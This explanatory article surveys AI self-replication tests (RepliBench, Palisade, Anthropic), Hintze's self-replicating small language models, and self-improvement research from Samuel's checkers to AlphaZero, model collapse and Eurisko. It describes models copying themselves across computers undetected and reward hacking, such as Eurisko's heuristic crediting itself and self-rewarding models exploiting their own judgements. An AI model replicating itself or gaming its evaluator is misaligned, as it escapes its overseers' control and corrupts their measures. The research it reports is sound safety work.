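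RepliBench is better at ruling out self-reproduction than at proving it. A model that can't do these tasks probably can't reproduce by itself, but one that can do each task separately may still fail at the whole sequence. If it has a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, its chance of completing all four in a row is about 13%. A system that can keep trying might eventually succeed if nobody notices the failures.

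AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 task families. The best model in early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. AISI still considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because its tasks are simplified and a model would have to complete several of them in sequence undetected. The models were also best at the early stages, obtaining money and computers, and worse at starting copies and keeping them running. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could reproduce in practice, or that it would try to do so without being instructed.

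More recent tests have covered the whole sequence. In a May 2026 study by Palisade Research, a chain of copies reached four deliberately weakened computers before the researchers stopped it, according to the Greek outlet LiFO's article *AI που «αντιγράφει τον εαυτό του»*.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its own tests of self-replication on 12 October 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete parts of the process but struggled to finish it. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models did finish it, in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic also warned that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

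*AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, in The Indian Express, cites critics of that warning who argue that the models are too big to move around efficiently and could not find enough computing power to run independently. The forecast also depends on the remaining obstacles being overcome as quickly as the earlier ones were. AISI's results give some reason to doubt this, because models had made the least progress on the later stages. But those results are from 2025, and the success of stronger models in Anthropic's tests suggests that models have since improved somewhat at those stages.

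Pan and colleagues and Palisade both told their models to copy themselves. In a report covering models released up to October 2025, AISI found no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes a test for this, in which a model is given an ordinary job, such as keeping a service running or spreading work across computers, and researchers record whether it copies itself along the way. Copying in such a test would not necessarily mean that the model was trying to survive, because engineers routinely start extra copies of a program to handle more work.

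### A text that trains its own copier

A line of models needs heritable variation to evolve. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a preprint from November, Hintze (2026) built small models that have it. The models pass on a text, which Hintze calls the genome, rather than their weights, which each new model learns from scratch.

The simplest genome is a Python program of 1,791 bytes, less than a page of text. It reproduces as follows:

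1. A surrounding program, which Hintze calls the box, runs the genome.
2. The genome writes a training program, which the box also runs. This builds a new model of about 1.2 million parameters and trains it to write out the genome in response to the prompt "Let there be life!"
3. The box gives the trained model this prompt, and the model writes a genome, one byte at a time.
4. The box runs the new genome, and the cycle begins again.

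The genome is therefore both run and learned, which is von Neumann's double use of the description. Mutations come from the writing step, where the model assigns a probability to every possible value of each byte and the box draws one at random according to those probabilities. A model that has memorised the genome well gives nearly all the probability to the right byte, but the box still occasionally draws a wrong one.

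Hintze followed one line for three generations and had each model write 20 genomes. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact copies. To write 1,791 bytes perfectly from memory 70% of the time, a model can get only about one byte in 5,000 wrong, if the errors are independent.

All the inexact copies failed to reproduce, because almost any change to working code breaks it. One mutant, for example, saved its trained model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", so the box could not find it.

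To test whether offspring can inherit a harmless mutation, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments to the genome, which the model must copy but Python ignores. In one offspring, the word "ever" became "evs." in a comment, and all 20 of its children had the same misspelling, as did all 20 children of one of those. The model had learned from the altered text, so it reproduced the alteration as faithfully as the rest. These models therefore have heritable variation, which copied weight files lack.

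They are language models only in a narrow sense. Each is trained to output one short program and has 1.2 million parameters, far fewer than even the small models in Anthropic's tests. A much larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, worked as a coding agent and wrote the genomes, including the first one, along with the box and the rest of the code. It also ran the experiments, while Hintze directed it and checked the results.

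Other large models can write such a genome. Hintze gave nine leading models a description of what the box does and allowed up to five attempts, with a report after each failure. Five of them wrote a genome whose offspring reproduced in turn. Two of seven open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters also did, but none of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally in compressed form did. The provider's content filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5 itself.

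### What the box supplied

The box ran the Python code, provided the computing power, prompted each model and drew the bytes. It also fixed the randomness of the draw, so a model could make fewer errors only by memorising its genome better. As a safety measure, the box blocked network access and kept the individual replicators, which Hintze calls organisms, out of each other's folders. This also prevented a child from copying its parent's weights.

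Hintze compares the box to the cell that a virus infects and argues that the models meet a Darwinian definition of life in the same way viruses do. The box does less than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, which copies and mutates its candidates itself, because here the parent's own weights produce the copy and its errors. The arrangement is much like Tierra's, where programs also copied themselves but relied on an interpreter that could not evolve.

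### Selection for better copying

The first genome copied itself too well to show much improvement, so Hintze designed one that copied itself poorly. It has 48 extra comment lines of simple arithmetic, such as subtracting 10 from a running total. The training program adds up the results and uses them to set the model's size, how fast it learns and how long it trains. A mutation in one of these lines changes how well the model learns without breaking the program. At the start, only about 5.5% of the offspring were exact copies.

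In a population of 100, each organism had the same computing budget *B*. Its own training cost *C*, and each offspring cost *R*, so an organism that worked could have

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{B - C}{R} \right\rfloor$$

offspring, where the brackets mean rounding down. The budget was 40 trillion operations and each offspring cost 1 trillion. Training the ancestor cost 15.6 trillion, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box pooled everyone's offspring and drew the next 100 at random, including any that didn't work.

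After 16 generations, the share of exact copies had risen from 5.5% to 92%. Nearly all the improvement came from two mutations that each deleted a line break. Each deletion joined two lines of arithmetic into one that the training program could not read, so the program skipped both. The first mutation made the model wider, and the second made it learn faster. All 88 working organisms in the last generation carried both mutations. The population had nearly died out early on, with only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms working in the first three generations after the ancestor's.

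These organisms spread without anyone scoring them, because they left more working descendants, as programs did in Tierra. But only their copying success rate improved, and it can't exceed 100%. This was also a single population, and others might have improved more slowly or died out in the early generations.

An earlier version of the experiment shows how much the evaluator matters. In that version, the box chose the parents whose training took the least computing, without checking whether their offspring could reproduce. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, so the population was extinct in generation 18.

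### Selection for something other than copying

Hintze next asked whether these models could adapt to a task. The task was a simple simulated game in which blocks fall towards a player that has to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. The player has a blind spot in the middle, so it can't reliably tell small blocks from large ones at a single glance and has to remember what it saw earlier. A string of 64 letters in the genome, called the controller, determines how the player moves and what it remembers.

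Random errors were too rare to change the controller quickly. The ancestor's training program therefore alters a few of the controller's 64 letters in the text that the new model learns from, but leaves the rest of the genome alone. Each child differs from its parent in about four letters of the controller and usually in nothing else.

Hintze followed a single line of descent instead of a population. At each step, the current model wrote 20 genomes, the box scored their controllers, and the line continued with the best one that could reproduce. The starting controller handled 47.5% of the blocks correctly. Within eight steps the line had passed 77.5%, the most a controller without memory can achieve, and at step 107 it reached 100%. This took an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor.

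The descendants of a language model can therefore adapt to something besides copying. But this is closer to breeding than to natural selection, because the box scored each controller and chose the parent. The language model doesn't seem to have helped with the search, since the controller improved about as fast when an ordinary program mutated it under the same selection rule. Like Barricelli's Tac Tix players, the line could improve only up to a limit, which it reached in 107 steps.

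The rest of the genome decayed because the box selected only on the game score. An early mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy. A later one damaged the part that varied the controller, so that part could no longer write three of its twelve letters.

Unselected material also decayed in two other lineages, where the box selected for copying that was accurate and used little computation. One lineage carried 100 questions and answers. After 300 steps, mutations had altered 26 of them, and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly, down from 100. The other carried an abridged short story, which lost its title and some of its words. This lineage cut the computation needed for a copy more than 20,000-fold, partly by dropping the attention layer, which relates each piece of text to what came before. A model can recite one fixed text without that layer, because it only needs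 to store which byte belongs at each position. Selection for copying with less computation made the model less capable of anything else.

### Passing on the weights

Retraining every child is slow, so Hintze also tried letting children inherit their parent's weights, which serve as the genome. The text each model writes is a program that copies the weights, changes a few at random, and includes a controller for the block game. The box favoured parents with better scores. Each child writes its own text from the weights it received, rather than inheriting its parent's text.

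Hintze ran populations of 100 models at four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Each model had 10,761 weights. The highest rate changed about one weight per copy, and the lowest changed about one weight every thirty copies. The ancestor's controller handled half of the blocks correctly. At every rate, the average among working models rose to between 57% and 60% and then stalled.

Meanwhile, fewer and fewer of the models could reproduce, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out. Harmful mutations built up faster than selection could remove them. About 70% of the text is code for copying, so most mutations that changed the text damaged this code instead of improving the controller.

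Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, a mutation independently led the models to write `#0` partway through the line of code that alters the weights. This turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the program still copied the weights but no longer changed them. The change spread because a model that copies itself exactly never has a damaged child. When Hintze gave exact copies a score of zero in 80 further populations, all 80 died out.

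Selection tends to lower mutation rates in living things too, but chance and the time and energy needed for accurate copying keep those rates above zero. A program's mutation rate can fall to zero because computers copy exactly by default. The frozen populations had evolved into the sort of copier that Pan and colleagues tested, which reproduces reliably without changing.

Inherited weights may still be able to evolve, since these results come from tiny models and a mutation method that changed the copying code and the controller alike. The controller line did much better because its changes fell mostly where they could help. Hintze leaves open whether someone could design a similar arrangement for weights.

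### Teaching a child what the parent knows

A useful language model contains far more information than would fit in a short program. Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, for example, on about 36 trillion tokens (fragments of words), although the model has only 0.6 billion parameters. A child model that started with random weights would have to learn all this from its parent.

Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base as the parent. The model was too small to compose a suitable genome itself, so Hintze first trained it to write one. The genome had the parent generate a large amount of text and trained the child to match the parent's probabilities for every next token. At regular intervals, the child also trained on writing the genome.

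The child learned the genome first. After about a billion tokens, most of the genomes it wrote were usable and many were exact copies. One child's genome trained a grandchild, though Hintze measured only the first generation.

The child learned much less of what its parent knew. Hintze measured how far each scored above chance on seven standard tests, and after 2 billion tokens of training the child had recovered about a third of its parent's margin. For example, if guessing would score 25% and the parent scored 70%, a child that recovered a third of the margin would score 40%. The best-fitting curve levels off at about 41% recovery however long the training, but a straight line fits the results just as well, so the limit is uncertain.

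Later generations would probably lose more, because each child learns only from its parent, and other researchers have found that models trained on model-written text lose rare material. If every generation kept a third of its parent's margin over chance, the great-grandchild would have less than 4% of the original model's margin. Selection could favour the children that lost least, but it couldn't restore a fact that the whole population had lost.

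Training the child on 2 billion tokens took about two days on a rented data-centre processor, at a cost of $100 to $200, or three days on a high-end consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that training a better child on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and that training 100 of them on one consumer card would take about four and a half years. Sixteen generations, the number in the earlier experiment, would take about 70 years. A company with thousands of processors could do it much faster, so cost alone would not stop every experimenter, but extra processors would not by themselves prevent the loss of knowledge.

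No single model yet combines the necessary abilities. The smallest model that wrote a working genome in Hintze's tests has 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the one that taught a child, and teaching a model that large would take far more computing power.

Hintze suggests a method that would take less computation, which is to copy the weights exactly and then briefly fine-tune the copy, or train it further, on a collection of texts that it also inherits. The copy would start with everything its parent had learned, and changes to the texts would provide variation. Other researchers have built parts of such a system, including models that generate their own training data and populations of models whose weights people merge and mutate. Hintze did not test the idea and knows of no system in which the texts themselves are inherited, mutate and undergo selection.

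## How far did machines that learn from their own results get?

The programs in Tierra and in Hintze's box could improve only by reproducing. A machine that adjusts itself in response to its own results can improve without reproducing, and some machines of this kind now play board games better than any person. This was not obviously possible in 1952, when Ashby, who built the homeostat, published *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* A machine follows its designer's instructions, so it may seem that it can't contain any knowledge of chess that the designer lacked.

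Ashby answered that it can, if it has a source of variation and a way of selecting among the results. Random changes produce new ways of playing, and the machine keeps the ones that win. The designer must be able to recognise a win but doesn't need to know how to get one.

This answer doesn't account for the number of games needed. A player defined by 30 yes-or-no choices has about a billion versions, and testing each in ten games would take about ten billion games, so a practical machine has to learn more from each game than who won.

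### Samuel's checkers program

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel found a way for his program to learn from almost every move. The program ran on an IBM 704 computer and usually took about 30 seconds per move. It looked at least three moves ahead, and further if a capture was pending, up to 20. It chose its moves as if its opponent would always make the reply that was worst for the program.

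Such a search almost never reaches the end of the game, so the program needs a way to judge unfinished positions. Samuel used a weighted sum of features, like the one in the machines Wiener described, and called it a scoring polynomial:

$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n.$$

Each *x* is a feature, such as how many more moves one side has available than the other, and each *w* is its weight.

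He tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions from its games along with their scores. If a position's score came from looking three moves ahead, and a three-move search in a later game ended at that position, the stored score in effect extended the search to six moves. The program gradually deleted positions that it didn't use again.

After storing about 53,000 positions, the program played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance. But its middle game hardly improved, because there are too many middle-game positions to memorise. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to play the middle game much better.

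The other method adjusted the weights. Nobody told the program the correct score for a position, but a score reached by looking ahead is usually more reliable than one calculated from the position alone. The program therefore used the look-ahead score to correct the earlier one. For each feature, it kept a number between −1 and 1 that measured how well the sign of that feature's contribution had matched the sign of the correction.

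Here is one update with made-up numbers. The program uses two features, mobility with a weight of 16, the highest it allows, and centre control with a weight of 4. In the current position mobility is +2 and centre control is −3, so the score is 16 × 2 + 4 × (−3) = 20. Looking ahead gives 32, so the first score was 12 too low. Mobility raised the score, and the correction also raises it, so mobility's record moves one-sixteenth of the way towards 1. Centre control lowered the score, so its record moves one-sixteenth of the way towards −1.

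| Feature | Old record | New record | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.40 | 0.4375 | 16 | 16 |
| Centre control | 0.20 | 0.125 | 4 | 2 |

The feature with the best record gets the maximum weight. If its record is between *n* and *n* + 1 times another feature's, its weight is 2ⁿ times the other's. Here the ratio of the records rises from 2 to 3.5, so the ratio of the weights rises from 4 to 8. The same position now scores 16 × 2 + 2 × (−3) = 26, which is closer to 32.

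The look-ahead score comes from the same weights that it corrects, so the program could have become consistent while learning nothing about checkers. Samuel pointed out that if a program just counted the squares on the board, its first score would always agree with its look-ahead score. He prevented this by including the difference in pieces as a feature that learning could not change. If he had reversed the sign of that feature, the program would have learned to get better at losing its pieces.

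### What Samuel's program achieved

Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights as it played, while Beta kept its weights fixed during each game. When Alpha won, Beta adopted its weights. After three losses, Alpha's most important weight was usually reset to zero to get it out of a dead end. Alpha won 16 of the 28 games in the first series, and by the end people described the program as a better-than-average player. But its learning was erratic, and it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner.

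Samuel himself then found and corrected several faults in the learning procedure. For example, new features were becoming dominant on too little evidence, so he introduced them less often. In the next series Alpha won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6, and its learning was much more stable. The results are not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights during some of the games.

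Samuel reported that a program could learn to play checkers better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, less than the 10 to 20 hours Wiener gave. That answers Ashby's question, though the standard was low. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) describes the programmer as not a very good checkers player.

The program became famous for beating Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the country's best players, in 1962. Nealey had no tournament results to support IBM's claim, according to an analysis by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later built a much stronger checkers program, reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey lost after moving the last piece that guarded his back row, although the program then made a blunder that would have let him draw. In a six-game rematch, Nealey won one game and drew the rest. In 1966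 the program lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were playing for the world championship.

Samuel supplied the rules, the importance given to having more pieces, and the learning procedure with its many thresholds. He also wrote the list of 38 other features, from which the program chose 16 at a time. He found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own features, and later blamed the limits of his list for the early plateau in its learning. He next tried signature tables, which recorded how features worked in combination instead of just adding them up. In an unpublished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), he admitted that his hopes for them "were never realized". Even players below master level found weaknesses and steered the program into positions it played very badly.

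### From backgammon to Go

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon overcame part of this limitation with a neural network that estimates the chance of winning from a description of the board. Adjustable units between the network's input and output can combine the inputs into new features, so nobody has to write all the features by hand.

TD-Gammon used temporal-difference learning, which resembles Samuel's method. After each move, the program adjusts its previous estimate towards its new one. If its estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, it might raise the earlier estimate to 51%. At the end of the game it uses the actual result, 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, which anchors the estimates as the difference in pieces did for Samuel.

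Tesauro reports in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* that his network reached a strong intermediate level by playing against itself, starting with random weights and only a raw description of the board. It came close to the best human players only after he added hand-designed features. This version stopped improving after about 1.5 million games, according to an encyclopedia article, *TD Gammon*.

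Backgammon suited self-play because the dice keep leading the players into new positions. Go proved much harder. Networks that learned it in the 1990s by self-play alone were far weaker than networks that were also trained on competent games and had a structure suited to the board.

In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at the company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its network receives a position and produces two things, an estimate of who will win and a probability for each possible move. Learning works as follows:

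1. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search of 1,600 simulated continuations.
2. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose by itself, and the program plays one of them.
3. After the game, the program trains the network to predict both the moves that the search preferred and the winner.
4. The improved network guides the next search, which can then find still better moves.

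AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by 100 games to 0. A larger network that trained for 40 days on 29 million games beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11.

Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, and a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network can keep learning from the search as long as the search finds better moves than the network does.

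AlphaZero, which followed, used one learning method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised processors. It then played 1,000 games against the leading chess program Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

### Why self-play went so far and then stopped

These programs had advantages that few other learners have. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a program can't be rewarded for a mistaken verdict. A computer can also simulate millions of games, starting each from a fresh board. In *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro cited clear measures and easy simulation as reasons for using board games in research.

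Self-play also gives a program an equally strong opponent. A beginner who always loses to a champion learns little from each result, because the loss was predictable. The result of a game between equals yields one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side has a 99% chance of winning yields only about 0.08 bits on average. When a program plays itself, its opponent improves at the same rate, so the results stay informative.

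However, an opponent that shares the learner's habits may never expose the flaws in them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained programs to exploit KataGo, a Go program that learns much as AlphaZero did. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They were poor players by ordinary standards, but they created unusual positions that KataGo misjudged. Samuel's much weaker program had the same problem with players below master level.

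AlphaZero's learning method worked for three games, but what it learned in one did not carry over to the others. Researchers gave it a new set of rules for each game and started again with random weights. Playing millions of games of Go could not teach it how a knight moves in chess, or lead it to try learning chess. Each game also limits how much a player can improve, as Tac Tix did for Barricelli's organisms. Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, but nobody knows the result of perfect play in chess or Go.

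The gains from self-play did not compound either. Each better network produced better games to learn from, but the method for learning from them stayed the same, and progress slowed as training continued.

### Language models that set their own problems

Language models have no single game to win, so researchers have tried having them practise on problems with checkable answers. In STaR, an early version published in 2022, people supplied the problems and their answers. A model wrote out its reasoning, and the procedure trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer.

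Andrew Zhao and colleagues went further in *Absolute Zero*, published in 2025, by having the model write the problems as well. It starts from a trivial example program and proposes three kinds of task. Take a short program that returns the second-largest number in a list:

- Given the program and the list 3, 9, 4, predict the output, which is 4.
- Given the program and the output 4, find a list that produces it. Any suitable list will do.
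- Given several lists and their outputs, write the program.

The same model proposes and solves the tasks, and a Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answers. The model receives a separate reward for each role. Proposing a task earns nothing if the model always or never solves it. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, so a task solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. This keeps the tasks difficult but possible, much as playing an equal opponent does.

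A coding model with 7 billion parameters gained about 10 percentage points on average across tests of programming and mathematics, although it had practised only on code. The gain was about 6 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13 for one with 14 billion. But the models had already trained on a huge amount of human writing and code, and people had written the Python interpreter and chosen the three kinds of task.

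*R-Zero*, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published later in 2025, trains a model without using a program to check answers. It makes two copies of the model, a challenger that writes mathematical questions and a solver that answers each one several times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct, and the challenger gets the highest reward when about half of the answers match it. A model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests over three rounds.

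But as the questions became harder, the majority answer's accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, so by then more than a third of the answers used for training were wrong. By contrast, the game results that AlphaZero learns from stay equally reliable throughout training.

It is also unclear how much a model gains by practising on problems with checkable answers. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that such training made models more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but that the original models solved as many problems or more when allowed hundreds of attempts. This suggests that training mostly made the models better at choosing among solutions they could already find. The same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia disputed that this was a general limit. They reported that a model trained for much longer found solutions that the original model had not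 found in any of its attempts.

Research on these methods has grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, nearly three-quarters of them posted in 2026. It found that training a model on its own output works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and less well elsewhere. When models rewarded themselves, they often learned to exploit their own judgements. Nearly all the papers study what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard. The survey is a better guide to what researchers are trying than to what will last, because the median paper was months old and automatic rules did most of the sorting.

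Letting a model reconsider its answers doesn't make its judgement reliable. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. They also describe a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision improved style and fluency much more than accuracy.

### What happens when nothing checks the output

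Repeatedly training a model on its own unchecked output can destroy information, an effect known as model collapse. To see why, suppose a library has 100 different stories. A copyist picks one at random, copies it, puts the original back, and repeats this until there are 100 copies. The library then keeps only the copies.

Some stories will have been copied more than once and others not at all. On average, about 63 of the original 100 survive. If the next copyist works only from the new collection, about 47 survive, and after ten rounds only about 16 do. Eventually every copy is of the same story. This happens even though no copyist makes a mistake or prefers one story to another, because a story that drops out can never return.

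Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly distorted text. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original data in the training set.

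Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that people do not usually delete their old data each time they train a model. They studied a simple statistical model in which each generation learns from data that earlier ones produced. When new data replaced the old, the error grew by the same amount in every generation. When new data was added to the old, including the original data, the error never exceeded about 1.64 times its value in the first generation. They saw the same pattern in small language models.

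### Zenil's limit

The computer scientist Hector Zenil argued in 2026 that self-training needs a continuing outside signal. He describes a sequence of models, each trained on a mixture of outside data and the previous model's output. He proves that if the outside share shrinks towards zero, the models lose variety and their representation of the world drifts.

Suppose a baker's records give an average loaf weight of 800 grams. Each year an assistant makes up 100 weights based on last year's average, then averages them to get this year's. If the made-up weights typically vary by 20 grams, each new average will typically differ from the previous one by about 2 grams. These errors don't reliably cancel, so after 100 years the average will typically be about 20 grams away from 800. Weighing some real loaves every year would keep the error from building up.

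Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that a shrinking share of outside data does not always cause collapse. In their accumulating collection, the original data's share of the total also keeps shrinking, but the error stays bounded. Zenil's conclusion therefore depends on how the outside data and the models' output are mixed.

AlphaZero also relied on an outside signal. It improved over millions of games without any human games to learn from, but the rules determined the result of every game it played. Those rules didn't have to change to remain useful, because the rules of chess contain enough information, in principle, to work out the best moves. AlphaZero used computation to find some of what they imply. A Python interpreter provides the same kind of signal for Absolute Zero. A system that trains on its own results therefore doesn't need a constant supply of new human data if it has a reliable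 checker, but it can learn only what that checker can test.

Zenil argues that training against an imperfect checker also leads to collapse. Whether it does must depend on the checker and how the training uses it, but on hard problems, even a checker that rarely makes mistakes can accept mostly wrong answers. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a very difficult problem and only one is right. A checker that accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones will accept the right answer and about ten wrong ones. More than 90% of the accepted answers would be wrong, even though the checker judges 99% of the attempts correctly.

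As a remedy, Zenil proposes having systems search for short programs that explain the data, instead of only imitating its statistical patterns. Such a program might predict cases that were not in the data, but someone or something would still have to check whether its predictions were true.

### Robots have to pay for every attempt

A robot can always get more feedback from the physical world, but every attempt takes time. A robot arm that tried to pick up an object once a minute without stopping would need more than nine years to make as many attempts as AlphaGo Zero played games in three days. One of the largest experiments with real robots, Google's QT-Opt, used about 580,000 grasp attempts by seven arms.

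*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares the conditions under which digital and physical systems learn. A program that fails a test can start again from a saved copy, but a robot that drops a glass needs someone to sweep up the pieces and find another glass. The robot's grippers also wear and its sensors drift, so a movement that worked last month may fail today, even if last month's software is restored.

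Checking the result is harder too. A sensor may register a successful grasp when the robot is only touching the object. If the robot trains on that reading, it will learn to repeat the touch. More practice may not help either, because a robot that chooses what to practise may keep repeating the grasps it already does well. Luo and colleagues cite work in which training on data that robots collected autonomously often improved performance modestly and then levelled off, and sometimes made performance worse.

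In simulation, a robot can practise with little effort and no manual resets, but it also learns the simulator's mistakes. Friction and contact are difficult to simulate accurately, and small errors can decide whether a grasp holds. Engineers can correct the simulation with data from real attempts, but collecting that data takes some of the effort that simulation saved.

Some recent systems change how a robot learns as well as how it moves. In Eureka, a language model rewrites the code that scores a simulated robot's performance, and in ENPIRE, coding agents use the results of robot experiments to modify the training software. Luo and colleagues find evidence in the research they reviewed that such learning procedures can improve, but they find no physical experiment that isolates a gain from recursion. They propose a two-round test of whether what a system learns from making one revision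 helps it make a better second one. On real robots, each round would need enough attempts to distinguish an improvement from luck, and every attempt wears the hardware slightly.

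## What do programs achieve when they rewrite their own code?

AlphaZero's learning method stayed fixed, but a program can also edit its own code, because a computer stores instructions in the same memory as data. Most changes break working code, so such a program needs a way to find the few that help. Designers have used the program's own estimates of what is useful, mathematical proof and, most recently, tests.

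### Eurisko's rules about rules

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, that he had supplied. In *EURISKO*, Lenat attributed AM's eventual failure to its inability to discover new heuristics. AM's successor, Eurisko, could create them. One heuristic was to make specialised versions of anything that was only occasionally useful. Eurisko treated heuristics like any other object, so it could apply this rule to other heuristics, or even to the rule itself. Each heuristic had a numerical worth that affected how much the program used it.

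Lenat reported that Eurisko produced nothing good for the first five years. The program did better after he rewrote it in a language that made heuristics much simpler to create and modify.

Eurisko became famous in 1981 by winning a national championship in a version of the game Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat gave the program the rules and the ship design limits. It simulated battles between fleets, worked out which design policies were winning and sometimes turned a lucky result into a new design rule. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, this took weeks and some 10,000 battles. The winning fleet consisted of many cheap, slow ships, though later descriptions disagree about whether they had heavy armour or almost none. The organisers changed the rules, but Eurisko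 found that a fleet could destroy its own ships, which let it keep much the same strategy and win again in 1982.

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%. Eurisko produced all the innovative designs and recognised the value of most of them. Lenat recognised the rest, and sometimes caught faults in its new design rules that would have wasted enormous amounts of time. A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suspects that even 40% is too much credit for Eurisko, because Lenat was promoting his software, but admits to knowing nothing about the game. On either view, Eurisko's self-modification worked with an expert watching and correcting it.

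Eurisko needed watching because a heuristic could raise its own worth number, which was part of the evaluator, without doing anything useful. One new heuristic quickly rose to almost the highest possible worth, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Eurisko's new heuristics never led to a long series of better ones. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed this to the amount of code each heuristic required. AM's mathematical concepts took only a few lines in the programming language Lisp, and a small change to those lines often gave another meaningful concept. Heuristics took much more code, so a small change to one rarely gave anything sensible. Lenat later concluded that such programs also stopped making progress because they had too little knowledge of the world. He spent the following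 decades on Cyc, a hand-built collection of everyday knowledge.

### A program that demands proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set a much stricter standard for accepting a change. His theoretical machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe:

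- how the hardware works, step by step
- the machine's own initial code
- whatever the designer knows about the environment
- the utility function, which states what counts as success and includes the cost of computing time.

The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine, along with a proof that running it now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine runs the program. The rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

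This rule takes possible later rewrites into account. A machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that making the present rewrite is better than waiting for any alternative. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, though only relative to the utility function, axioms and search procedure that the designer supplied.

Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful, and even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to ignore them. In practice, the larger obstacle is that many ordinary improvements are hard to prove. Schmidhuber gives an easy case, in which the machine doubles the speed of a routine it will use for a long time. It is much harder to prove that a coding program would benefit from a tool for running tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in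 *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the benefit depends on the language model's training and on the task, and a tool that helps in one set-up may hinder the program in another. A proof would need axioms that predict how a network with billions of parameters responds to a new tool, and nobody has such axioms.

Finding the proofs is also very slow. The initial searcher tries out small programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. If the language has ten instructions, each extra instruction cuts a program's share to a tenth, so a 20-instruction program gets one part in 10²⁰ of the search time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the whole search takes about 10²³ steps, or three million years at a billion steps a second. The machine could in principle speed up its searcher, but it would first have to find a proof using the original, slow one.

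### Tests instead of proofs

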